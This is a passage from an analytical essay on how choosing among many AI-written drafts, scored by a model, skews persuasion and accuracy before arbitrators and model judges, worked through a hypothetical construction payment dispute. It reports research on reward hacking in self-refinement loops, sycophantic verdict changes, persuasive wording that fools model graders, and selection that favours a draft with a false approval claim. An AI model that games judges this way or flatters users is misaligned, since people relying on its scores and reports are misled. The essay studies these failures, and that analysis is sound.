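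The evidence is weaker for sales than for social media. For Llama, misrepresentation rose from about 23 flagged pitches out of 1,024 to about 27, which is less than the variation between repeated checks of the untrained model's pitches. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method in the table produced the 14% rise (from 2.28% to 2.60%) and a gain of 5.93 points.

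El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by traits such as age, education and income instead of biographies. Approval rose again. On average, misrepresentation in sales rose by 18%, but election disinformation did not change. In the one case they tested with people, participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the simulated result.

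Unlike selecting drafts, training changes what the model writes on every later attempt. It can turn a feature of the winning texts, such as precise numbers, into a general habit. Choosing between two drafts can at most double the share of any kind of text, so selection alone could have raised Qwen's disinformation on social media from 1.66% to no more than 3.32%, but training raised it to 4.79%.

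Training on persuasive text doesn't always reduce accuracy. When Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama models on 9,270 highly persuasive conversations, the share of accurate claims rose by nearly 5 percentage points. The models' persuasiveness hardly changed, perhaps because they learned to imitate the style of successful conversations without learning which reply would work on a particular person.

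### From conversation to written submission

A statement of claim is a fixed text, and fixed texts were less persuasive than conversations in the 2025 experiments. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and conversations with it had a 41% larger effect. A message from GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 6.9 points, and conversations with it had a 52% larger effect. The researchers applied best-of-n only to conversations, so they did not measure how selection would affect a written message's persuasiveness or accuracy.

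The gain of 2.32 points also came from repeated selection. Choosing the best of 12 replies produces a KL divergence of about 1.57 nats, which adds up to about 11 nats over a conversation with seven replies, about the average length. A contractor choosing a single statement would need roughly 160,000 drafts to match that selection pressure, so choosing among 12 statements could have a smaller effect on both persuasion and accuracy.

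*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) compared successive stages of training in an experiment on written texts. For the experiment, 835 people in the US read short arguments on ten political questions. The researchers trained a small Llama model first on conspiracy websites, mainly so that it would stop refusing requests to persuade, then on persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments.

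The second stage increased the average change in attitude from 0.10 to 0.18 on the study's scale, a modest effect of 0.30 standard deviations. The third stage, which used the kind of comparison used to train reward models, did not significantly improve on this, with an average of about 0.19. This is nearly the reverse of the 2025 result, where fine-tuning on successful conversations added nothing significant and a selector added a lot. But the third stage trained the model further rather than selecting among drafts, and it reused data from the second stage, so it may have added little new information. Dalmiere and colleagues did not measure accuracy.

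The audience matters as much as the format. Participants in the political experiments gave an opinion, often after less than ten minutes of conversation, and had no duty to decide correctly. An arbitrator can check statements against a contract, invoices and emails, and has to give reasons. False claims that a survey participant would miss may therefore fail in a dispute, especially if they concern a document in the file. A false claim about a conversation at the site is harder to catch if the arbitrator has no independent record of it.

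A model that judges the statement may respond differently from either of them. It can compare every claim with the file without getting tired, but rhetoric can still affect its scores. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Can You Trick the Grader?* that persuasive wording raised the scores of wrong mathematical answers with all 14 model judges they tested. A contractor's selector could likewise favour drafts with such wording, whether or not the wording would sway a human arbitrator.

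## Does an opponent correct the distortion?

Participants in the persuasion experiments heard only one side. A payment dispute has two sides, and the owner knows whether it signed the third order and has good reason to point out a false claim about it. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of an opponent in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Heavier selection of arguments by a model's score made the judge less accurate when there was a single advocate, but more accurate when two opposing advocates both selected their arguments this way.

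### One advocate or two

The experiment used difficult reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. Each question had a right answer and a plausible wrong one. The advocates could read the whole story, typically about 7,000 tokens, but the judges could not read any of it and depended on what the advocates chose to tell them.

In a debate, two copies of a language model argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and each could respond to the other's earlier arguments. In a "consultancy", a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and answered questions. The advocates wrote 16 versions of each argument, and GPT-4-Turbo picked the most persuasive. It had a prompt much like the judge's and no access to the story. Since the two debaters wrote simultaneously, GPT-4-Turbo compared the versions against a dummy reply that only asserted the other answer.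 Similarly, the contractor chooses a statement without knowing what the owner will file.

| | Human judges | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| No advocate | 60% | 48% |
| One advocate | 78% | 54% |
| Two opposing advocates | 88% | 76% |

These are the percentages of questions the judges answered correctly, and guessing would give 50%. The language-model judge scored 92.5% when it could read the story.

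Khan and colleagues then varied the amount of selection. With a single advocate, picking from more versions helped the wrong side more than the right side, and the model judge's accuracy fell. They suggest that chatbot training had already made the models good at arguing for right answers and bad at arguing for wrong ones, so selection had more room to improve the wrong side's arguments. Consistent with this, in the debates, the 16 versions of an argument for the wrong answer varied more in score than those for the right answer. A wider spread means a larger gain from picking the best.

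For debates, they ran a tournament among 20 debaters, built from four language models with different amounts of selection or revision. Debaters that were more persuasive overall gained more from arguing for the right answer, and the judge was more accurate when two copies of such a debater argued against each other. Much of the variation in persuasiveness came from the choice of language model, but picking from more versions also made the same model more persuasive and the judge more accurate. For GPT-4-Turbo, this benefit levelled off at about 16 versions.

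The human judges' mistakes suggest why an opponent matters. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts for all 161 wrong verdicts in their final test. In 74% of the wrong verdicts with a single advocate, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of an advocate who was hiding it. In a debate, the opponent can supply that evidence. The most common problem in debates, found in 67% of wrong verdicts, was that the advocate for the right answer had chosen poor quotations. So if the contractor's chosen draft leaves out an awkward email, the owner can correct the omission, but only by finding the email and seeing why it matters.

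### Judges who did not do the selecting

GPT-4-Turbo was both the selector and the main judge in these tests. Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo were less accurate when judging the same debates, but their accuracy also improved with more persuasive debaters. So selection on both sides also helped judges whose scores weren't used to select.

The match between selector and judge still mattered. When Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Base, a version without chatbot training, as the selector, GPT-4-Turbo judged less accurately, and its accuracy improved less clearly as debaters became more persuasive. GPT-4-Base also strongly favoured answers in a particular position, so it may simply have been a poor selector.

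Human judges were also less accurate when they heard debaters that the model judges had rated as weak. But they were almost equally accurate with two of these weak debaters, even though the models had rated the two far apart. Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that what persuades people differs from what persuades models, which is another example of the selector–judge gap.

### What the result depended on

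A program marked the quotations that matched the story word for word, and the researchers told the judges to trust only those. When the researchers removed quotations, accuracy fell with one advocate and with two, because an advocate for the wrong answer could invent a story to fit it. Accuracy was highest when the advocates could only quote, since any prose of their own helped the side arguing for the wrong answer.

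The researchers also limited length, because the model judges preferred longer arguments even when they were worse. A single advocate could write up to 300 words per round and each debater up to 150, so the judge read at most 900 words either way. Both debaters had the same complete text, so neither could rely on a document the other hadn't seen.

Finally, the judges who gained from hearing an opponent needed the advocates' information. On nine of ten standard tests where a GPT-4 judge knew as much as the debaters, it was less accurate after hearing a debate than when it answered alone. An arbitrator who has the contract, invoices and emails may therefore gain less from the owner's reply than those judges gained from an opponent.

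The dispute over the third order closely resembles the version of the experiment without quotations, because the owner can deny the contractor's account of the conversation but can't quote anything against it.

### Attacking each draft before choosing

Khan and colleagues measured whether the judge reached the right answer. In a 2026 experiment, the research group Arcadia Alignment measured whether the selected text was correct, which is a closer measure of the merit of the contractor's statement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 problems, and a weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the probability that each was correct. The researchers used this data to calculate what would happen if a writer submitted the highest-scoring of up to 20 solutions.

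On ten programming problems, selection raised the judge's estimate but lowered the share of solutions that were correct. This is overoptimization in the strict sense, with correctness as the gold score, and it appeared within 20 drafts. On ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from coloured grids and applies it to a new grid, the same kind of selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. The judge's estimates evidently tracked correctness better on these puzzles than on the programming problems.

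The researchers had Claude write 50 critiques of every solution, each arguing that it was wrong, and the judge scored the solution after reading a critique. When they selected solutions by these scores, accuracy on the programming problems no longer fell. Letting Claude answer the critique raised accuracy further on programming and on the puzzles, but lowered it on formal mathematical proofs. Accuracy on programming still fell when Claude was given more room to think before writing its solutions, as much as the longest critique and rebuttal took, so the benefit there came from more than extra computation.

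Picking the most damaging of ten critiques made no measurable difference compared with using an ordinary one. Arcadia Alignment calls this result inconclusive because the sample was too small to detect a modest benefit. A follow-up comment on the post reports that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while searching for the most damaging critique helped little, except on programming problems where Claude could also respond.

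In one published example, Claude's solution to a problem about a random walk on a tree used a wrong formula. After a weak critique, the judge still gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique applied the formula to a tree with two branches of length one, where it gives 6 steps, and gave the correct answer as 4. The judge's estimate dropped to zero.

But the correct answer is 5. The first step reaches one of the two branches, and each further attempt takes two steps and has an even chance of reaching the other branch, so the expected total is 1 + 2 × 2. The critique was right that the formula fails, but the judge accepted it even though its arithmetic was wrong. The judge might well have accepted a confident but false counterexample to a correct solution too.

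The contractor could use this method by having its assistant write the owner's likely reply to each of the 16 drafts, then choosing the draft that scores best when the selector reads it with its reply. Draft 9 would lose much of its advantage if the simulated owner asked to see the third signed order. But the evidence for doing this is thin. The experiment had only 28 problems, chosen because Claude solved them sometimes but not usually, and all of them had answers that a computer could check. Few objections to a construction claim are as decisive as an input that makes a program fail.

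### Better and worse legal advocates

Real legal disputes often have no agreed correct answer. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) studied 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the human judges had disagreed. Four language models wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side and were told to be honest and faithful to the facts. Twenty model configurations then decided the cases after reading the facts and one argument for each party, with the two arguments always written by different models.

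Each advocate argued both sides, assigned at random, so a judge unaffected by the quality of the argument would have ruled for each about half the time. Every judge was affected, with the more successful advocate in a pairing winning 58% to 70% of cases on average, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to 91% of cases, again depending on the judge.

The better-written side may therefore keep its advantage even against an opponent. However, these results come from close cases, where good argument ought to matter, so they can't show whether the judges went wrong. They also compare different writers rather than selected and unselected drafts.

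Suttle and Lillis ran two further tests that help explain the results. In the first, they swapped the order of the parties in the pairing of GPT-5.1 with GPT-4o, usually the most lopsided one. In the second, they had each judge decide on the facts alone, then gave it only GPT-5.1's argument for the opposite conclusion. The table shows six of the 20 configurations. For Gemini, the last two columns come from the newer version 3.1.

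| Judge | Strongest advocate beats weakest | Verdict changes when the order is swapped | Verdict changes after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 (chat) | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| Qwen3-32B (thinking) | 82% | 26% | 93% |
| GPT-5-nano (minimal reasoning) | 63% | 58% | 82% |

A one-sided argument usually changed GPT-5-nano's verdict, and swapping the order of the parties changed it about as often as if the model had tossed a coin, even though it looks like the most independent judge in the first column. Suttle and Lillis infer that the smallest models resist a better advocate because they can't tell which of two arguments is stronger. With such a judge, an opponent cancels the effect of the contractor's selection, but the strength of the contractor's case may also count for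 little.

The large commercial models seldom changed their verdicts after a one-sided argument, yet the better advocate still had a clear advantage when both sides argued. A 67% win rate implies that swapping the advocates would change about a third of the verdicts, which is hard to reconcile with 7% in the one-sided test. A weak argument may harm a party more than no argument. Chance may also have contributed, because all the judges saw the same random pairings, and an advocate that happened to get the easier side more often would look better with every judge.

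Claude Sonnet 4.5 also changed its verdict more often when the one-sided argument came as a reply to its own first decision, in 55% of trials instead of 11%. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. If a contractor argues with a chatbot about the case and then asks it to rate the drafts, the chatbot may already have shifted toward the contractor's view, which the arbitrator's system would not have done.

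Substance explained some of the advocates' success. When an advocate that had seen the arguments from the real case faced a copy of itself that hadn't, it won more often than the copy in all eight comparisons, though usually by a small margin. The model judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, but neither of the two law graduates who compared the arguments ranked it last. The graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs of arguments, so even a good selector could only roughly predict which draft a particular arbitrator would prefer.

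Padding did not work reliably either. The four Qwen configurations favoured the side that made more separate arguments, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the side that made fewer. A contractor whose selector rewards long lists of points could do worse with a judge that prefers short ones.

### What model judges resist

Some appeals that work on people may also fail on a model judge. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) repeated an experiment in which 31 US federal judges decided a simulated war-crimes appeal, using materials that included briefs from both sides. The original experiment varied whether precedent supported the conviction and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant.

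The human judges were more lenient towards the sympathetic defendant and did not consistently follow precedent. GPT-4o, run 25 times on each of the four versions, consistently followed precedent and was no more lenient towards the sympathetic defendant. When precedent supported convicting that defendant, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, compared with about 40% of the human judges. Telling it that real judges are influenced by sympathy did not make it more lenient.

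Not every model showed this resistance. Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant, as did GPT-4.1 at one of two randomness settings, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher on him at one setting. GPT-4o received in full the agreed facts and the briefs, which contained the subtle cues. This casts doubt on Posner and Saran's suggestion that it missed the cues because it received summaries of the longest documents.

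For the contractor, this suggests that a draft about a small firm struggling to pay its workers may do worse with a model than with a person. We can infer little from it about draft 4, with its confident legal prose, or draft 9, with its false statement, because Posner and Saran did not vary how well the briefs were argued or whether they were accurate. A model that follows precedent faithfully can still accept a false account of the facts.

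### Sixteen drafts against one

Suppose the contractor files the best of its 16 statements and the owner files the first reply its assistant writes. As in the earlier example, the judge is a model similar to the selector, and the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.6. Selection therefore raises the judge's score for the contractor's statement by 1.06 standard deviations.

Suppose the judge adds each statement's score to any support the documents give that side, and rules for the side with the higher total. The table gives the contractor's approximate chance of winning the claim for the third order. In the last column, the documents favour the owner by one standard deviation of a draft's score, so the owner ought to win.

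| Contractor's drafts | Owner's drafts | Documents evenly balanced | Documents favour the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 24% |
| 16 | 1 | 79% | 52% |
| 16 | 4 | 64% | 33% |
| 16 | 16 | 50% | 21% |

When only the contractor selects among drafts, the judge reaches the right result in the last column 48% of the time, down from 76% with single drafts. An opponent who files an unselected reply therefore corrects only part of the distortion. Letting the owner select from four drafts restores most of the lost accuracy, because the first few drafts bring the largest gains.

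Khan and colleagues' tournament measured the effect of unequal selection. They rated persuasiveness with Elo, the chess system in which the difference between two ratings predicts each side's chance of winning. Claude 2.1 picking the best of four versions of each argument rated 79 points above Claude 2.1 writing one, which corresponds to a 61% chance of winning, averaged over arguing for the right and the wrong answer. The model behind the table predicts 68% for four drafts against one. The measured advantage may be smaller because the evidence in the story often settles the question however well each side argues.

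If the documents are balanced and the owner has only one draft, a selector that scores drafts exactly as the judge does would raise the contractor's 79% to 94%. The AAA's Resolution Simulator might give a contractor part of that gain.

### When both sides select

With 16 drafts on each side, the average gains cancel, and the judge reaches the right result 79% of the time, up from 76% with single drafts. The judge does better because the best of 16 drafts varies less in quality than a single draft, so luck matters less. Khan and colleagues also found that selection on both sides helps the judge, but they explain it differently. In their debates, the side with the right answer gained more from being persuasive.

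The gains cancel only if both sides can gain equally from selection. Suppose the contractor's drafts vary 1.5 times as much as the owner's because some of them make bold false claims. When the documents favour the owner, the contractor would then win 29% of the time if each side wrote one draft, and 38% if each side selected from 16. Selection by both parties would therefore make the wrong result more likely, and the owner could not fix this by picking a better-written reply.

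The owner can instead rebut the false claim directly. By the earlier estimate, once the contractor's selector has accepted the statement that the owner approved all three orders in writing, the judge accepts it too 49% of the time. If the owner's reply points out the missing signature in four cases out of five, and the judge then always checks, that rate falls to about 10%. One draft is enough if it addresses the right point and the owner has seen the contractor's statement before replying. If both sides file at the same time, as Khan and colleagues' debaters did in each round, the owner needs another round to reply.

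Selecting is still worthwhile for each party, whatever the other does. If the third order is worth $16,000 and the documents are balanced, going from 1 draft to 16 raises a party's chance by 29 percentage points, from 50% to 79% against an opponent who doesn't select and from 21% to 50% against one who does. Either gain is worth about $4,600 on average. But if both select, they are back at 50% and have both paid for the extra drafts, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. The incentive to add more drafts soon weakens, since a party that goes from 16 to 32 while the other stays at 16 raises its chance only to about 56%, which is worth about $900.

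The computing cost is small. Arcadia Alignment generated 52,500 texts per problem for about $500, or roughly one cent each, so 16 statements with 16 simulated replies to each would cost about $3, and perhaps several times that for longer documents. Checking takes people's time, which costs more. Someone on the contractor's side has to read the chosen statement for claims that the documents don't support, and the owner has to answer every claim in it, including those that are there only because the selector scored them highly.

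## How much selection does an ordinary writing assistant apply?

Most people who write with an AI assistant ask for one complete draft, occasionally two or three, and decide what to keep by reading. This selection is weak, and very little of it favours drafts that a model would score highly. Selection can be much stronger when software chooses, for instance when a product samples several replies and shows only one, or when an agent keeps redrafting until a rating is high enough.

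The table places these uses on the KL scale, assuming independent drafts.

| Use | KL divergence (nats) | Who or what chooses |
|---|---|---|
| One draft, sent as it is | 0 | Nobody |
| Best of 3 drafts | 0.43 | Usually the writer |
| Best of 4 replies, picked before the user sees any | 0.64 per reply | A hidden reward model |
| Fresh drafts until one scores in the top 5% | 3.00 | A model |
| Best of 8 versions for each of 3 sections | 3.61 | The writer or a model |
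| Repeated revision, merging drafts, editing by hand | No figure | Varies |

The last row has no figure because the formulas only cover picking one of the texts the assistant wrote for a single request.

### Turns are not drafts

Studies of AI-assisted writing usually count messages, which overstates the amount of selection. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026), 100 people each wrote a short story with a chatbot's help, taking 3.57 turns on average (standard deviation 3.23). If every turn had produced an independent story, picking the best would apply about 0.55 nats of selection.

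But only 30% of the requests were for a full story, or 1.07 per person. Another 38% asked for edits, and most of the rest asked for advice or small corrections. Since 91% of participants requested at least one full story, only about 16 of these requests among all 100 people could have been repeats. In a second experiment, participants wrote a sales pitch for a camera, which is closer to the contractor's task, and 83% of those with AI access requested at least one full draft.

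Counting uses of a rewrite button can also overstate how many full drafts a person chooses from. In *GhostWriter*, Yeh, Ramos and colleagues (2024) tested an AI text editor with 18 employees of a technology company, who used its rewrite feature an average of 3.52 times per task. The feature rewrote the passage they highlighted, which was often just part of the document. Participants asked for full drafts only 30 times in 36 sessions.

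Jelson, Manesh and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays*, observed 77 college students writing an argumentative essay with the option of using ChatGPT. Half of them sent two messages or fewer. Twelve read a ChatGPT essay and asked for a different version. The heaviest user sent 27 messages. Even if each had produced a new essay, picking the best of the 27 would apply only 2.33 nats of selection.

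Higher stakes might lead people to ask for more drafts, and a contractor with $48,000 at issue has more reason to persist than a student in a study. Jo and Raghavan tested incentives by paying some participants for originality and others for technical quality. In the short-story experiment, those paid for originality spent up to 50% more time writing prompts. In both experiments, the originality group copied less of the AI's text into their final version, and much of the extra variety in their work seems to have come from their own edits. A contractor might respond differently, though, because the goal is to win rather than to be original.

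### What large logs add

Records of real use are much larger, but they mix careful work with idle experiments. Mysore, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Prototypical Human-AI Collaboration Behaviors from LLM-Assisted Writing in the Wild*, analysed 250,000 writing sessions on Microsoft's Bing Copilot and 68,000 from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Users sent about two follow-up messages per session, but the researchers excluded sessions with only one user message, so the average for all writing sessions must be lower.

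Many of those follow-ups restated the request, added detail or asked a question about the text. Requests for more output were also common, but often had nothing to do with choosing among drafts. When people writing scripts asked for more, for example, they mostly wanted the next part of a long text. People did ask for alternatives, sometimes ten at once, when they wanted a product name or an email subject line.

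The closest figure to a regeneration rate comes from *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), a paper on training models with users' conversations. In WildChat conversations with more than one user message, 4.77% of user messages asked the model to try again without saying what was wrong, and another 26.51% asked for a new attempt and gave feedback. First requests and new requests together made up 67.47%, so users asked for a plain retry about once for every 14 requests. If each retry gave the user a fair choice between two independent answers, selection would average about 0.01 nats per request. The true figure could be higher because presses of a "regenerate" button may not appear as messages.

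Counts per conversation miss a lot of repeated work. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) collected 275,635 story requests from WildChat and grouped versions of the same prompt. When a prompt was an edited version of an earlier one, the earlier one was in a different conversation 94.2% of the time. A contractor who opens a new chat for each attempt at a statement would likewise look like several people who each wanted one.

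Even with this correction, most people tried few versions. About three quarters of the groups contained a single prompt. The rest had a median of 3 versions and a mean of 8.47, and the largest had 1,811. The mean is much higher than the median because a few people returned to the same idea many times. They were mostly writing stories for themselves, so the largest groups are weak evidence of how many versions someone would try of a legal claim.

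Drafts from edited prompts also don't count as repeated draws from one source, since each edit changes which texts are likely. In principle, editing the prompt could change the text more than choosing among drafts does. Deshmukh and colleagues examined 600 prompts that users had revised at least three times in a row and measured how distinctive the resulting stories' vocabulary was compared with other users' stories. Distinctiveness increased only slightly from the first version to the last.

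### Choosing by taste

A writer who reads three drafts and keeps a favourite applies the same amount of selection as a model choosing among three, 0.43 nats. But the writer chooses by their own taste, which may match a model judge's only loosely.

In the earlier example, merit made up a quarter of the variance in both a person's and a model's scores, and the two shared no biases, so their scores have a correlation of 0.25. If the person picks the best of three drafts, it scores 0.85 standard deviations above average by their own standard but only 0.21 by the model's, which is about a quarter of a point on the contractor's 10-point scale. By comparison, choosing the best of 16 drafts with a model similar to the judge gained 1.3 points.

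An honest contractor who was at the site also knows that the owner never signed the third order, and would reject draft 9 however good it sounds. A model given only the draft can't reject it on those grounds. Selection by taste can therefore improve accuracy where selection by score often can't, if the person reads carefully and wants the statement to be true.

People sometimes ask a model for feedback on their writing. Seven of the 77 students in the study by Jelson and colleagues asked ChatGPT for feedback on their essay, and at least one told it to act as the teacher and give a grade out of 100. In Yeh and colleagues' study, 3 of the 134 instructions that people applied to a selected passage asked for suggestions or criticism. Grading becomes selection only when the writer gets grades for several drafts and submits the one with the highest grade.

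Writers often keep much of the assistant's text. In *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI* (Ivanova, Fedorova and Artemova, 2025), 36 freelance writers used a chatbot of their choice to write an advertisement for a local event. In 58% of cases, the writer made only minor changes to the AI's version. Fifteen of the students in Jelson and colleagues' study handed in essays that ChatGPT had written in full. For these writers, the developer's training of the assistant probably affects the text more than their own selection does.

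### Mixing parts of several drafts

The freelance writers went through 1 to 18 rounds with the chatbot. Ivanova and colleagues describe two main approaches. One was to specify the tone and audience, then ask for targeted revisions. The other was to request several variations and combine them into a final draft. Combining variations can apply much stronger selection than it seems to.

Suppose the contractor's statement has three sections, one for each piece of extra work, and the assistant writes eight versions of each. The contractor picks the best version of every section. Each choice applies 1.20 nats of selection, and because the sections are independent, the three choices add up to 3.61 nats. That matches picking the best of 100 complete statements, although the assistant has written only enough text for eight. This is possible because the 24 section drafts can be combined into 8 × 8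 × 8 = 512 statements.

If the sections contribute equally and independently to the selector's score, the best combination is expected to score 2.47 standard deviations above average, almost as high as the 2.51 expected for the best of 100 complete drafts. In practice the gain would be smaller, since sections chosen separately may repeat or contradict each other.

People rarely compare many drafts when they write with a chatbot, partly because it is awkward. *ABScribe* (Reza, Laundry and colleagues, 2024) describes an editor that stores alternative versions of a passage in the same place, so that a writer can switch between them. Twelve writers explored eight variations of each of three passages, once with this editor and once with an ordinary one that had a chatbot beside it. They tended to settle on one version quickly in the ordinary editor, to keep the document tidy, but kept several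 and compared them in the new one.

The researchers set the number eight, so it doesn't show how many versions people would choose to make. Most of the versions also came from specific instructions, such as making the passage longer or more formal, so the calculation for independent versions doesn't apply directly. Still, the result suggests that the low counts in other studies partly reflect how chatbots display text. A writing product with a good comparison view could raise those counts without changing the model.

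### Selection the user does not see

In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe their company Chai Research's app for chatting with fictional characters and artificial friends. For each reply, the language model wrote four candidates, and the user saw only the one that a reward model scored highest.

The reward model predicted whether the user would keep talking and would not press the button for a new reply. The company trained it on millions of individual users' reactions, recorded in past conversations, and then used its scores to choose replies for everyone. In a 30-day test, the version trained to predict both raised the share of users still active at the end by about 30%.

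Going from 4 candidates to 8 lengthened conversations by 6.9%, and going from 4 to 16 lengthened them by 13.6%. The gain at 16 is about twice the gain at 8, close to what the bell curve predicts, so there was no sign of a turning point by 16. The company stayed with 4 because generating twice as many candidates cost twice as much, and users talked roughly 3% less when replies took one second longer.

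Choosing the best of four candidates applies only 0.64 nats of selection per reply, but this adds up to 6.4 nats over ten replies. Hidden selection can also combine with the user's own. Suppose the contractor's assistant secretly picked the best of four candidates for each draft, and the contractor then used the same reward model to choose among 16 drafts. The winner would be the best of 64, at 3.17 nats instead of the 1.84 from the contractor's choice alone. If the contractor chose by a standard unrelated to the reward model's, the 0.64 and 1.84 nats would add up to 2.48.

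The Chai system was a 2023 entertainment product, so it isn't evidence that today's writing assistants secretly generate several replies and show only one. But a user can't tell from a reply whether the assistant generated others.

Training is a more common form of hidden selection. Irvine and colleagues modelled their method on InstructGPT, an OpenAI system that popularized reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this technique, a developer retrains the language model to score well with a reward model. An assistant trained this way tends to write text the reward model would score highly, even when the user asks for only one draft.

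This training should not be added to the figures in the table, because they measure how far selection moves a text from what the trained assistant would write in one try. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so their nats are not comparable. If both parties to a dispute use the same assistant, they also start with the same advantage from its training.

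In the third case, a contractor tells an AI agent to write statements until one gets a 9 from a model judge. If scores average 7.0 with a standard deviation of 1.2, about 5% of drafts reach 9. An agent that starts afresh each time needs about 20 drafts on average, and the result is as strongly selected as the best of a fixed batch of 54. The contractor may never learn how many drafts the agent discarded.

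### What the drafts cost

Cost is no longer much of an obstacle to strong selection. The table assumes, for illustration, that a model costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and that an 800-word statement is about 1,100 tokens. The third column includes the cost of a 15,000-token case file, which the assistant reads before writing each draft and the selector reads before scoring each draft. The last column shows how long a person would need to read the drafts at 240 words per minute.

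| Drafts | Writing only | Writing and scoring with the case file | Time for a person to read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $0.18 | $1.20 | 53 minutes |
| 100 | $1.10 | $7.30 | 5.6 hours |
| 1,000 | $11 | $73 | 56 hours |

These amounts seem to be of the right order, since Arcadia Alignment's experiment cost roughly one cent per text. A model that reasons at length before writing would cost more. For example, 5,000 tokens of reasoning would add five cents per draft. But even at ten times the prices in the table, 100 drafts with the case file would cost $73 in a dispute over $48,000.

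Reading time is a much tighter limit. A careful contractor might read 16 statements in an evening, but hardly anyone will read 1,000. A writer who picks from hundreds of drafts almost certainly relies on a model's score, at least to produce a shortlist. Selection therefore tends to stay weak when writers judge drafts by taste, though scoring by a model can make it strong at little expense.

### Editing one text for a higher score

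Many people who want a better score ask a model what is wrong with the text, have it make the changes, and repeat the process instead of drawing new drafts. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of this on 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications.

One language model served as both judge and author. It rated each essay from 1 to 10 with a written rubric, suggested improvements, and then rewrote the essay accordingly. After five rounds, the researchers had six versions of each essay, including the original. Human readers with a background in the humanities then rated the versions with the same rubric. Three people rated each version, and nobody saw two versions of the same essay.

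With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human readers rated the original essays similarly, but the judge rated the rewritten essays much higher than the readers did. In the last round, the human ratings fell and the judge's did not. Grammar and punctuation were the exception, with both sets of ratings rising steadily. On depth, detail and style, the human ratings either stopped rising after the first round or dropped in later ones.

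GPT-3.5 also rated each version without seeing the earlier versions or feedback, and these ratings stayed close to the human ones. The inflated scores therefore came from using a judge that had taken part in the editing. The same model was much more reliable when it saw only the version it was rating.

Another test varied how many previous rounds the author and judge could see. When both saw one, the judge's ratings clearly diverged from the human ratings, and when both saw three, the gap was larger. When one saw a single round and the other saw three, the gap was not statistically significant.

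Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and the judge make the same mistakes about quality because they are the same model. This can't be the whole explanation, since the judge without the history was also GPT-3.5 and its ratings were not inflated. A judge whose history includes its own request for more vivid detail may reward that detail even if the essay has become worse. Similarly, Suttle and Lillis found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict far more often after an argument that replied to the model's own earlier decision.

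GPT-4 did better. Its ratings were still higher than the human ones, especially in the middle rounds, but the human ratings were rising again by the end. Better models may be less prone to the problem, but two models, both now old, are weak evidence for a trend. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models also make more similar mistakes, which could make any remaining inflation harder to detect with a second model.

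This editing loop can't be placed on the scale of nats because the author wrote only one new version per round, starting from the previous one, so nobody chose among drafts. The results also don't establish five rounds as a general turning point, because the experiment covered only 23 essays and the outcome depended on the model and on what it could see. The human readers rated writing quality, so the fall in their ratings doesn't show whether the essays became less truthful.

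For the contractor, the most useful finding is that the fresh judge's ratings matched people's. After five rounds of editing, the contractor could have each of the six versions rated in its own new conversation, which might show that the second was better than the sixth. This would not remove a bias the model had from the start, such as one toward confident legal prose. It also would not catch a false date that the assistant added in round three, unless the new conversation included the invoices.

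## When is choosing drafts gaming, and what can a judge do about it?

A contractor who files the best-rated of 16 statements could be gaming the process in at least four senses:

- the statement has less merit than a single draft would have had;
- its score rises more than its merit does;
- the contractor chose it for the judge's likely reaction and not for its content;
- the contractor knows that the advantage is undeserved.

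The table applies these criteria to the three drafts from the payment dispute. It assumes that the contractor filed each one because a model rated it highest.

| Criterion | Draft 4 (confident prose) | Draft 9 (false approval) | Draft 13 (candid) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merit falls | Yes | Yes | No |
| Selector's score rises more than merit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chosen for the judge's reaction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
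| Party knows the gain is undeserved | No | Yes, if it read the draft | No |

A ban on choosing by predicted reaction would prohibit draft 13, which helps the arbitrator most, but allow draft 9 if the contractor picked it by taste, knowing that the owner never signed the third order. The knowledge criterion gets both cases right, but under it a contractor could benefit from not reading the draft the selector picked. Not having read it is a weak excuse, since an 800-word statement takes about three minutes to read.

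A test for gaming that compares the rise in score with the rise in merit would flag nearly everyone who chooses between drafts. Suppose a contractor writes two drafts and files the one an adviser prefers. Even if the adviser is unbiased and their opinion has a correlation of 0.9 with merit, only 81% of the rise in the adviser's score reflects a rise in merit, and the rest is noise.

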